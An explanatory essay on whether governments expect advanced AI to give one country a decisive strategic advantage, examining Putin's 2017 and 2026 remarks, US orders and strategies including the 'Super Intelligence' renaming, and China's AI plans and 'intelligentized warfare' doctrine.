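# Do governments expect a decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI, and are they right to?

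## What did Putin claim in 2017, and what would a decisive strategic advantage be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, identifying a vehicle in a photograph or writing software. Governments now treat it as a source of national power, and some of their leaders have said that whichever country leads in AI will lead, or even rule, the others. Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, made the best-known version of that claim on 1 September 2017. Writers on AI call the outcome he seemed to describe a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead in technology or other power large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. Putin's claim is relevant both to whether governments expect AI to bring such a lead and to whether they are right to expect it, but people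 usually quote it without the rest of what he said that day.

### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin held a "national open lesson" in the Yaroslavl Region about choosing a career. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to follow it online. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are largely about competition. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had better technology and administration, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He named promising fields, including space, energy, biology and cognitive science. He did not list AI, and his famous sentence about AI is not in these opening remarks.

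English-speaking readers know Putin's remark through the press. *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, published by the defence news site The War Zone, quotes him as saying "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) has almost the same quotation but opens with a paraphrase, in which whoever reaches a "breakthrough" in AI will come to dominate the world. In Fox Business' *Russia's Putin*, the country that masters AI also becomes the "leader in military might". Both paraphrases make the claim stronger. Many countries lead in a field without having made the kind of breakthrough the Associated Press describes, one that shuts everyone else out. As for Fox Business' military claim, The War Zone's interpretation was that Putin had not been talking specifically about military uses.

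At the same event, Putin also spoke of AI's "colossal opportunities" and of threats that are hard to predict. He called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, or, in the translation on the news site GantNews, for any one "pair of hands" to hold one. He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it already did with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that a side whose drones lost to the enemy's would have to surrender.

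These remarks are hard to reconcile with Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. If he is right, a leader that shared its know-how would be giving up that power, and no government would seriously offer to do so. Perhaps he was speaking loosely to teenagers. Or perhaps he opposed a monopoly because Russia was unlikely to be the country that held it. The nuclear comparison fits this second reading. Russia sells power reactors abroad but keeps its warheads, so if it shared AI on the same terms, it would give up little that matters in a war.

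### What "decisive" means

The standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Bostrom asked whether one project might get so far ahead of its competitors that it could take complete control of the world, and he used the term for a lead of that size.

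A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar. The holder has to be able to overcome all of its rivals, including whatever they would do in response once they saw what was coming. Being the strongest state, or being able to beat any one rival, is not enough. The size of the lead therefore depends as much on what the rivals have as on the leader's own technology.

The definition also requires only the ability to dominate, so a state could have a decisive advantage and never use it. That makes such an advantage hard to detect from outside. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it did not take over the world, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. The American monopoly was probably not decisive, given how few bombs there were at first, but the fact that the United States did not dominate the world can't prove this, because it did not try.

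Two more terms need defining, since people in this debate tend to use them interchangeably. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of them. A country with AGI would have something like a vast extra supply of competent staff. That would be very valuable, but its rivals have competent staff too and can hire or train more. A country with superintelligence might have inventions and plans that its rivals could not match with any number of people. Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage rests mainly on superintelligence, and on the chance that AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took weeks, a project a few months ahead might complete the step before the runner-up began it.

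The projects Bostrom wrote about could belong to a state or to a company. A government gains a decisive advantage from a private laboratory only if it can direct what the laboratory does with its system, so a lead held by a country's firms does not by itself mean that the state will dominate.

The press reports from Yaroslavl contain none of this vocabulary. Putin spoke of leadership in "this sphere", meaning AI in general. He has since come across the stronger idea of AGI. In a December 2024 speech, he said that a growing number of experts expected progress in machine reasoning to produce "strong" artificial intelligence, the usual Russian name for AGI.

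### Three strengths of expectation

A leader who emphasizes the importance of AI may hold any of three beliefs, which can be compared by what each implies for the country that comes second.

The weakest claim, *importance*, is that AI matters greatly to national power, as electricity did. A country that adopts it late will be poorer and have a worse-equipped army. This can be true without any country ruling another, and many countries can benefit from AI at once.

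Someone who expects an *edge* thinks the leading country gains an advantage over the others, such as winning contests it would otherwise have lost, setting technical standards, or anticipating more in a crisis. But a country that is behind can still contest that advantage by copying the technology, buying it from a third party, finding allies, or falling back on weapons that do not depend on AI.

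If the winner has a *decisive advantage* in Bostrom's sense, the country that comes second has no such recourse and stays independent only if the winner allows it.

Taken literally, Putin's sentence describes the third of these, since "ruler of the world" leaves no room for a strong second place. But his remark about drones describes how one side loses one war, which implies only an edge, though possibly a very large one. He was also speaking at a lesson meant to interest teenagers in science, and may have used a grand phrase simply to say that AI matters a lot. The Russian words, *vlastelin mira*, have a storybook ring and are also the title of a 1920s science-fiction novel by Alexander Belyaev about a man who learns to control minds at a distance. That wording alone is too little to support a theory of Russian strategy.

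Putin returned to the claim on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the yearly conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. In the fullest English version of the speech, Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he recalls saying that a country which achieved leadership in AI would become master of the world. He adds that the situation has since "changed dramatically", and that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or lasting development. He says a country also has to reorganise its management, production and social services around the technology. TASS's *IN BRIEF*, the state news agency's digest of the speech, gives the same substance and adds the claim that AI will spread until it becomes a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". RBC's headline, *Путин пересмотрел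 свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), translates as "Putin has revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI".

The revision is odd because Putin said that the world had changed since 2017, not that he had been wrong then. This implies that leadership in AI *would* have brought mastery in 2017, when the systems were far weaker, but no longer does. Bostrom argues the opposite, that the leader stands to gain more as AI approaches superintelligence. The two views can be reconciled only if they are about different things. In 2026 Putin was talking about a technology whose benefits come through *diffusion*, its spread through an economy until it is in ordinary use, and a head start in the laboratory is worth much less there. That is a belief in AI's importance, with perhaps some edge for whoever adopts it best. It is also a convenient belief for the president of a country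 that does not have the leading models, so the new statement's modesty alone is not a reason to think it more sincere than the old one.

### Reading belief from conduct

Speeches commit governments to little, so one can look instead at actions that require them to give something up. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers, inferring what people like from what they buy at given prices rather than by asking them. Applied to states, it means looking at budgets, secrecy rules and forgone sales for signs of what a government believes and values.

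A government that really expected AI to be decisive would spend on the scale of a war, taking money from things that voters and generals want. It would vet staff, keep results secret, and would hardly allow the best systems to be sold to the public. It would also refuse to sell rivals the inputs, even at a heavy loss to its own firms. The American government did all of this for the atomic bomb. It paid for a huge secret programme during the Second World War, and in 1944 it joined Britain in a trust to buy up uranium ore.

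A little arithmetic shows how strong the implication is. Let *V* be what a government thinks it would gain by winning, *c* the cost of some extra effort, and *d* the amount by which that effort raises its chance of winning. The effort is worth making whenever

*d* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the government values mastery of the world at a hundred years of national output, and the extra effort costs one per cent of one year's output. Then the effort is worthwhile if *d* exceeds 0.01/100, or one in ten thousand. Someone who believed the sentence literally should expect *d* to exceed that easily.

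So low spending has two possible explanations. Either *V* is much smaller than the speeches suggest, or the government thinks that *d* is practically zero because it cannot win whatever it does. For a country far behind, the second explanation is a serious one. But it has to be close to complete hopelessness to do the job, and even a hopeless contestant has reason to pay for keeping the others from winning. (No finance ministry reasons like this, of course. Governments neglect small chances of enormous outcomes all the time, as most of them did with pandemics before 2020, so the inequality says what the belief would justify and is a poor forecast of any actual budget.)

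The method is less reliable for states than for shoppers, because a shopper is one person and a state has ministries that want different things. Mint's *Russia's AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions*, which relays New York Times reporting, describes technocrats in Moscow pushing AI forward while security officials check Russian models for compliance with censorship rules. It is unclear which group's actions reveal Russia's preference. Governments also change, and a budget may outlast the ministers who believed in it. A single act can also serve several aims. A ban on selling chips may slow a rival's army, protect a home industry or give diplomats something to trade away, and the customs records would look the same whichever aim the government had.

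If a government spends little on AI when it could afford more, that is fairly strong evidence that it does not expect a decisive advantage. High spending does not show that it expects one, because an edge over a dangerous rival can justify large sums by itself.

### Russia's own conduct

Russia should be an easy case to judge, because Putin has led the country ever since he made the claim. The state took two years to produce an AI strategy, which Putin approved by decree on 10 October 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree used the ordinary instruments of a development programme. It required the government to set up a federal project on AI, report to the president once a year and set money aside for the strategy in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030.

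In November 2023 Putin warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* contrasted this promise with a count of notable AI systems, of which one was Russian and sixteen were American. Putin approved the revised strategy in February 2024. According to the Институт развития информационного общества (2024), a Russian institute that studies the information society, carrying it out could add up to 11.2 trillion roubles to the economy. That was roughly $120 billion at the time, compared with annual output of about $2 trillion. The gain would be worthwhile, but it is far smaller than anything that mastery of the world would be worth.

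Computing power is the scarcer resource. Putin said at AI Journey in 2025 that the growth of nuclear energy would let Russia keep expanding it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. But data centres also need chips, and Mint reports that Russian models depend heavily on American and Chinese hardware, which sanctions have made expensive and hard to get. Military spending has drawn money away from other sectors, many technology workers have left the country since the invasion of Ukraine, and in 2026 Ukrainian drones struck several of the most powerful data centres. That November, Putin proposed a public-private partnership scheme to build data centres faster, according to Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). A week earlier, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in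 Shenzhen, he had claimed a "global advantage" for Russia in AI, according to *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) from the state broadcaster RT. Russia's computing resources don't seem to support that claim.

By 2026 Russia was plainly unable to compete for first place in AI. But inability does not explain its record from September 2017 to February 2022, when it was at peace with most of its suppliers and could buy foreign chips far more easily. Lack of money alone does not explain the later years either, because Russia found enormous sums for the war in Ukraine, which also brought on the harshest sanctions and drove many of its engineers abroad. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, though the war had left the country in ruins, and the Soviet Union tested one four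 years later. A Russian government that thought AI was the same sort of prize had that precedent to follow.

The Russian state has steadily pursued independence from foreign suppliers. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the Education Ministry hurriedly rewrote a patriotic lesson for older pupils in late 2024, after Putin talked about "sovereign" AI at the Valdai forum, to build it around his words. In the 2026 speech, according to TASS's digest, he warned against a repeat of the day when someone abroad presses a "button" and everything stops working, and against foreign models that quietly spread foreign values to millions of Russians. Domestic models that trail the world's best would be a poor way to win a race for mastery, but they are reasonable insurance against being cut off for a government that thinks AI is important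 and fears someone else's advantage.

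## What do American leaders and strategy documents expect from AI?

Russia is so far behind in AI that its government may have seen little point in planning to win. The United States is a better test of what governments expect. Its companies have built most of the leading models, so if any government could gain a decisive advantage from AI, it is probably the American one. American officials also describe AI as a race that their country must win.

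American leaders are less clear about what they think the winner gets. Since January 2025 officials' favourite word has been "dominance", which could mean dominance *in* AI, where a country's companies have the best models and the most customers, or dominance *through* AI, where the country can force other states to do what it wants. The first does not guarantee the second. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, but this has not given any country control over the rest of the world.

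How much weight a statement carries also depends on who makes it. A president's executive order directs federal agencies, and a department's strategy directs its own staff. Members of an advisory commission can recommend anything, and they don't have to find the money for it. Legislators and former officials speak for themselves.

### Two warnings about falling behind

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or to compete in an age of AI. They argued that machines that perceive and act faster and more accurately than people give their owners a competitive advantage in any field, civilian or military. A competitive advantage need not be decisive, and the commissioners also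 feared that China could overtake the United States within a decade, so the American lead they described was not decisive.

President Joe Biden turned much of the same worry into policy in his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. He told agencies to adopt AI quickly, though with safeguards, because the country could otherwise lose ground to its strategic competitors. That reasoning implies a continuing contest. Biden also wanted the United States to help write international rules for AI, which would matter much less to a state that expected to be able to dictate them soon.

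### The call for a Manhattan Project

A month later, another advisory group, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by the leaders of both parties in Congress, went much further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as evidence that Americans have come to believe a race is already under way.

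The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. They also proposed giving AI equipment the highest priority rating in defence procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Measures like these make most sense if the first country to reach AGI gains something that the second can't soon match. The recommendation therefore implies a decisive advantage, although the commissioners did not explicitly describe one. The commission's recommendations are not binding.

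The Manhattan Project came up again in November 2025, when President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission. *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025), an article on the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, described the mission as an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale. Its purpose is to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, manufacturing and quantum science by giving scientists better AI and computing. That would be valuable to a country with rivals, but it is a more modest aim than racing to build AGI.

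### What "dominance" means in Trump's orders

On 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office, Trump issued an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). A country can only sustain dominance it already has, so he must have meant the position American firms held in early 2025, when no AI system allowed Washington to dictate to Beijing. He also gave "economic competitiveness" as one of the policy's purposes, which presupposes competitors.

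The same order called for an action plan, and in July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Winning the Race* argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, although the title suggests a race with a finish line. The plan listed nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission. In the same month, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, from the chips to the finished applications. Governments take such steps when they want foreign customers to depend on their firms. That dependence can be a considerable advantage, but the customers can usually find another supplier eventually.

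The National Security Strategy of November 2025 gives AI a smaller place. It says that the United States wants its technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world. It also rejects global domination as an American goal, while promising to prevent other states from achieving it. A government can reject that goal and still expect to be able to dominate, but strategists who expected AI to make this possible soon would probably have said more about AI.

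The strongest wording in any of these orders came a month later, when Trump opened *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by claiming that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". This means that leading in AI would help the United States dominate other fields. But "many domains" is not all of them, and "promote" is a weak verb for a technology expected to give its owner control of the world. The claim also had a domestic purpose, because it introduced an order meant to stop states from each regulating AI in their own way.

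Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the armed forces in January 2026. He wanted them to put AI first in everything they did, and to be able to use the newest commercial models within thirty days of public release. Foreign armies can often get publicly released models too, so American forces gain an advantage only if they adopt them sooner or use them better. They would have to win that advantage again with every new model, so it would be an edge rather than a decisive advantage.

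By June 2026 the administration was worrying more about the country's own weak points. In Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), Trump again promised to enhance "our global AI dominance", but much of the order's policy is about protecting government and private computer systems from attack and stopping adversaries from stealing American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". The administration evidently believes that rivals with weaker AI can still do the United States serious harm.

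### Slogans about winning

Politicians are less careful when they speak for themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, two Republican legislators made similar arguments at an event on export controls, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Senator Jim Banks called the AI race a moral one that the country could not afford to lose. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI "has the ability to create superpowers" and compared it to the spider that turned Peter Parker into Spider-Man, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Supervillains are usually a match for the hero, so even this comparison implies that the loser would keep considerable power.

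Trump's own slogan is harder to classify. In September 2026, while arguing that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues from the New York Times). This is close to Putin's 2017 sentence, except that Trump didn't say what the winner wins. If he meant everything, he was describing a decisive advantage. But he also insisted that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so", which sounds like a lead the country has to maintain year after year rather than a race that somebody finishes. Taken literally, the slogan implies a decisive advantage, but it would be rash to conclude that Trump holds a worked-out belief in one.

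### Why "Super Intelligence" is only a name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A reader who knows how Bostrom uses the term could easily conclude that the American government now expects machines far more intelligent than people, or believes it already has them.

The text of the order, which is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not support that conclusion. Trump defined the new term as covering the technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A bank's fraud filter and software that suggests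 films both fit this definition, so the term "Super Intelligence" in a federal press release now covers them too.

Trump did ask his science adviser to propose a better definition for Congress within sixty days, by 28 November, that would reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order. But in that opening he praised systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans do new things in science and medicine. He did not mention any rival country, any military use, or machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

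A simpler explanation for the new name is that the old one had become unpopular. The Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to improve public perceptions of AI. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", apparently objecting to the word "artificial".

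The new name also cost almost nothing to adopt, and the only expense Trump's order assigned was the cost of publishing it. The name is therefore little evidence of what the government believes, since Trump could have signed the order whether or not he expected superintelligence soon.

American statements about AI are now harder to interpret. An official who promises that the country will lead in "Super Intelligence" may mean chatbots, targeting software or a machine that could outthink any general staff in the world, so use of the term is not enough to show that the government expects the last of these.

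### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after signing the order, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Trump put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the agency that manages the civil service.

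The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government's role should be. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The members will also look at dangers to banks, power supplies, farming and water, and at whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Much of this is ordinary work for regulators. Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that the Force would do even that, since a task force can't make binding rules.

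Clayton gave the clearest account of what the administration expects from winning. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He explained that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would leave the United States better able to deal with them. He was describing an edge rather than a decisive advantage. If he thought the runner-up would be at the winner's mercy, he would probably have used a stronger word than "high", although he may have been understating the risk.

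Clayton said much the same in a television interview in October, after the Force's first meeting. According to Frudd's report in the Epoch Times, he said that the Chinese, the Russians, the Iranians and the North Koreans all had "significant technical capability" and that "We need to stay ahead of them." Few people think that North Korea could be the first country to build superintelligence, so if it belongs on the list, the danger Clayton has in mind must include what a country can do with less advanced AI. He also called winning the race a "national security prerogative" in response to the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. He said the case showed how far people would go to supplant American leadership "or at least stay close to us".

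At the meeting, the Force planned how to carry out an accord that technology companies had signed with Trump. It also asked the president's scientific advisers to study the risks and arranged for the Department of Labor to report regularly on how AI was affecting jobs.

The Justice Department has since set up its own "Super Intelligence" task force, under a memorandum of 13 October that it announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the mandate that American leadership in the field "be safeguarded against compromise". The task force's prosecutors will concentrate on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. The department is again treating the American lead as an edge, because it thinks others could damage or steal it.

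### What former officials told OpenAI

Former officials can be franker, and some of them expect less from AI than the slogans suggest. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with senior figures in national security. The eighteen people thanked in it are mostly former officials or managers of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

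The interviewees often said that the decisive factor was whether armed forces and other institutions could integrate AI into their work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. On this view, having the best models would not be enough to give a country even a modest advantage.

Others expected more. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said the most important thing was "to get there first". He thought that whoever quietly used AI to deliver fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". Of all the remarks Pruet and colleagues quote, this comes closest to describing a decisive advantage, although the advantage is economic rather than military. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, imagined discoveries "bubbling up around the world" in new places. That could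 upset the balance of power without giving any one country control of it.

Pruet and colleagues do not choose between these views. They think much depends on whether AI improves gradually or abruptly as developers put more resources into it. A country that is behind loses little by waiting if progress is gradual, but if progress is abrupt, a small lead might be decisive, and the country behind has a stronger reason to attack first. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

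OpenAI published the study, its staff wrote it, and its chief economist was one of the eighteen interviewees. The company sells AI to governments, and Pruet and colleagues concluded that governments need better information from AI laboratories. They also proposed that countries track their "National Inference Compute", a measure of how much useful output their computers can produce by running AI models. This measure would make building more data centres look like building national power. Pruet and colleagues selected the quotations and did not say how many interviewees held each view. Their main finding, that nobody knows whether AI will be decisive, is still fairly credible, because a company trying to convince governments that it will be is unlikely to report such doubt. But OpenAI also benefits from uncertainty if governments think that only the laboratories can reduce it.

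### How many of these texts promise a decisive advantage?

The table leaves out interviews and the remarks of individual officials and legislators, except for Trump's slogan.

| Date | Text | Standing | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, final report | Advice | Edge |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | Policy | Edge |
| November 2024 | US-China commission's AGI recommendation | Advice | Decisive, by implication |
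| January 2025 | Order on AI dominance | Policy | Edge |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy | Edge |
| November 2025 | National Security Strategy | Policy | Edge |
| December 2025 | Order on a national framework | Policy | Edge |
| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Policy | Edge |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Policy | Edge |
| September 2026 | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Slogan | Decisive, if literal |
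| September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" order | Policy | Importance |
| October 2026 | Announcement of the Super Intelligence Force | Policy | Edge |
| October 2026 | Justice Department memorandum | Policy | Edge |

None of the thirteen texts states that AI will give one country a decisive advantage. Two imply it, but neither is adopted policy. Ten describe an edge, and the order that introduced the name "Super Intelligence" claims only that the technology is important. The December 2025 order is the doubtful case. If its phrase "dominance across many domains" means dominance over other states, three texts imply a decisive advantage, and one of them is adopted policy.

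## Do China and other states expect the same prize?

American officials justify their race for AI by pointing to China. If Chinese leaders think that the winner will dominate everyone else, the Americans have good reason to hurry, whether or not that belief is true. China's main plans for AI are public and have been translated into English, and ministries and local governments have to carry them out. But the plans are written in set phrases, and the translation of a single word can make a hope for an advantage read as a bid for supremacy.

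### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin's remark in Yaroslavl, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan calls AI a "strategic technology", says that China should build a "first-mover advantage" in it, and sets three deadlines, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

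| Deadline | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

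The 2030 goal comes closest to Putin's language, but an innovation centre attracts researchers and companies and has no authority over other countries. The planners may also have meant one leading centre among several, since Chinese has no articles and *zhuyao*, the word translated as "primary", can also mean "major". They described reaching the goal as a foundation for becoming an economic power, which suggests a more limited aim than mastery of the world. The sums also fit an industrial plan. Ten trillion yuan was about $1.5 trillion in 2017, and China's annual output had passed 140 trillion yuan by 2025.

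The planners thought China was behind, and listed original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among its weaknesses. They wanted AI in factories, hospitals, courts and old-age care, and they mentioned national defence throughout, usually as one use among many. They also made open-source sharing a basic principle, which, like Putin's promise to share, is hard to reconcile with a bid for mastery. Overall, the plan reflects a belief that AI would give China an advantage, but not a decisive one.

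### What Xi Jinping told the Politburo

Xi Jinping has held two study sessions on AI with the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. The first was in October 2018 and the second was on 25 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model not far behind the best American ones.

State media published a summary of what Xi said at the second session, and translations of its key phrase differ. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI. In *April Politburo study session*, from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, he wants it to "gain the advantage". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, he urges his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity". The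 Chinese phrase is 占领先机、赢得优势. *Xianji* is an early opportunity, and *youshi* is the ordinary word for an advantage, which Chinese economists also use in "comparative advantage". Xi was telling the Politburo to seek an early advantage, and nothing in the phrase corresponds to "decisive".

Most of the session was about how to get one. Xi told officials to "face disparities head-on" and to develop chips and basic software that China itself could control. The official theme included an instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

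Xi also said that AI could be "an international public good", and promised to help poorer countries develop it. Putin used the same idea in November 2026, but China's version has some action behind it, because Chinese companies have released many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The releases are partly self-interested. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, calls them a rational strategy for firms that are short of computing power, which give their models away and compete on efficiency. The government has allowed the releases, which again suggests that it does not expect a decisive advantage.

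### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

Chinese planners have since become more interested in getting people to use AI. The phrase "AI Plus", which means adding AI to everything else, dates from the government's 2024 work report, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). The State Council turned it into a detailed policy in August 2025. It wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

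These are targets for diffusion, and China could meet them with models that trail the best American ones by a year. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the policy as treating AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in almost every industry, as electricity is. The policy expresses a belief only in AI's importance more clearly than any other Chinese document, although the planners no doubt hope that using AI everywhere will also give China an edge over countries that don't.

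China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. The planners want China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", in the translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. They tell officials to seize the advantage in AI's "industrial applications". One of their main objectives for science and technology is a "leading or co-leading position" in more fields. Their willingness to co-lead suggests that they want an edge over rivals but don't expect one country to end up on top of all the others.

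Chorzempa thinks the plan has a lot in common with the American AI Action Plan, because both governments want to speed up AI and present it as crucial to strategic competition. But the Americans described the prize in stronger terms, as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati says that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and she warns that embracing it so completely does not guarantee success. But a government can bet heavily on AI simply because it needs new sources of growth. The five-year plan cites weak demand, an ageing population and troubled local finances, and Beijing would want AI to raise productivity even if China had no rivals.

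### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military officers, by contrast, expect AI to bring a new kind of war, which they call "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*). In their account, armies first mechanised by acquiring tanks, ships and aircraft, then "informatized" by linking those weapons to sensors and command posts, so that the side that saw more could strike first. Once both sides can see a great deal, the hard part is making sense of it in time. In an intelligentized war, AI would sort the data, propose or choose a response and direct large numbers of unmanned weapons. The side with the faster system would act before the other understood what was happening.

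Xi told the party congress in October 2017 to speed up this work, and the government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), part of the annual report in which the US-China commission (USCC) called for a Manhattan Project, mentions decision-making and "cognitive warfare", the attempt to shape what an enemy perceives and believes.

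Chen Hanghui, an officer at the Chinese army's command college, wrote of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds and commanders have to hand decisions over to machines. If he is right, an army that waited for people to decide would lose to one that did not, even if the slower army had more troops and better weapons. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* introduced his argument to English readers in November 2017. Other Chinese writers talk of winning *zhizhiquan*, or command of intelligence, by analogy with command of the air.

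Command of the air can decide a battle and sometimes a war, but the United States had it over Afghanistan for twenty years and the Taliban still won. So even if Chinese officers got everything they hope for, they would have only a large edge in a particular war. They have most reason to prepare for a war over Taiwan, where a few days' advantage might be enough. Winning that war would be an enormous gain for Beijing and a disaster for Taiwan, but the United States would still have its economy, most of its allies and its nuclear weapons.

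Chinese military writers also like AI because it might let a weaker force overtake a stronger one. The Americans have decades of experience with aircraft carriers and stealth bombers, and a new kind of war would make some of that experience less useful. This hope is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with a belief in permanent advantage, because the next new technology may let another follower overtake the leader.

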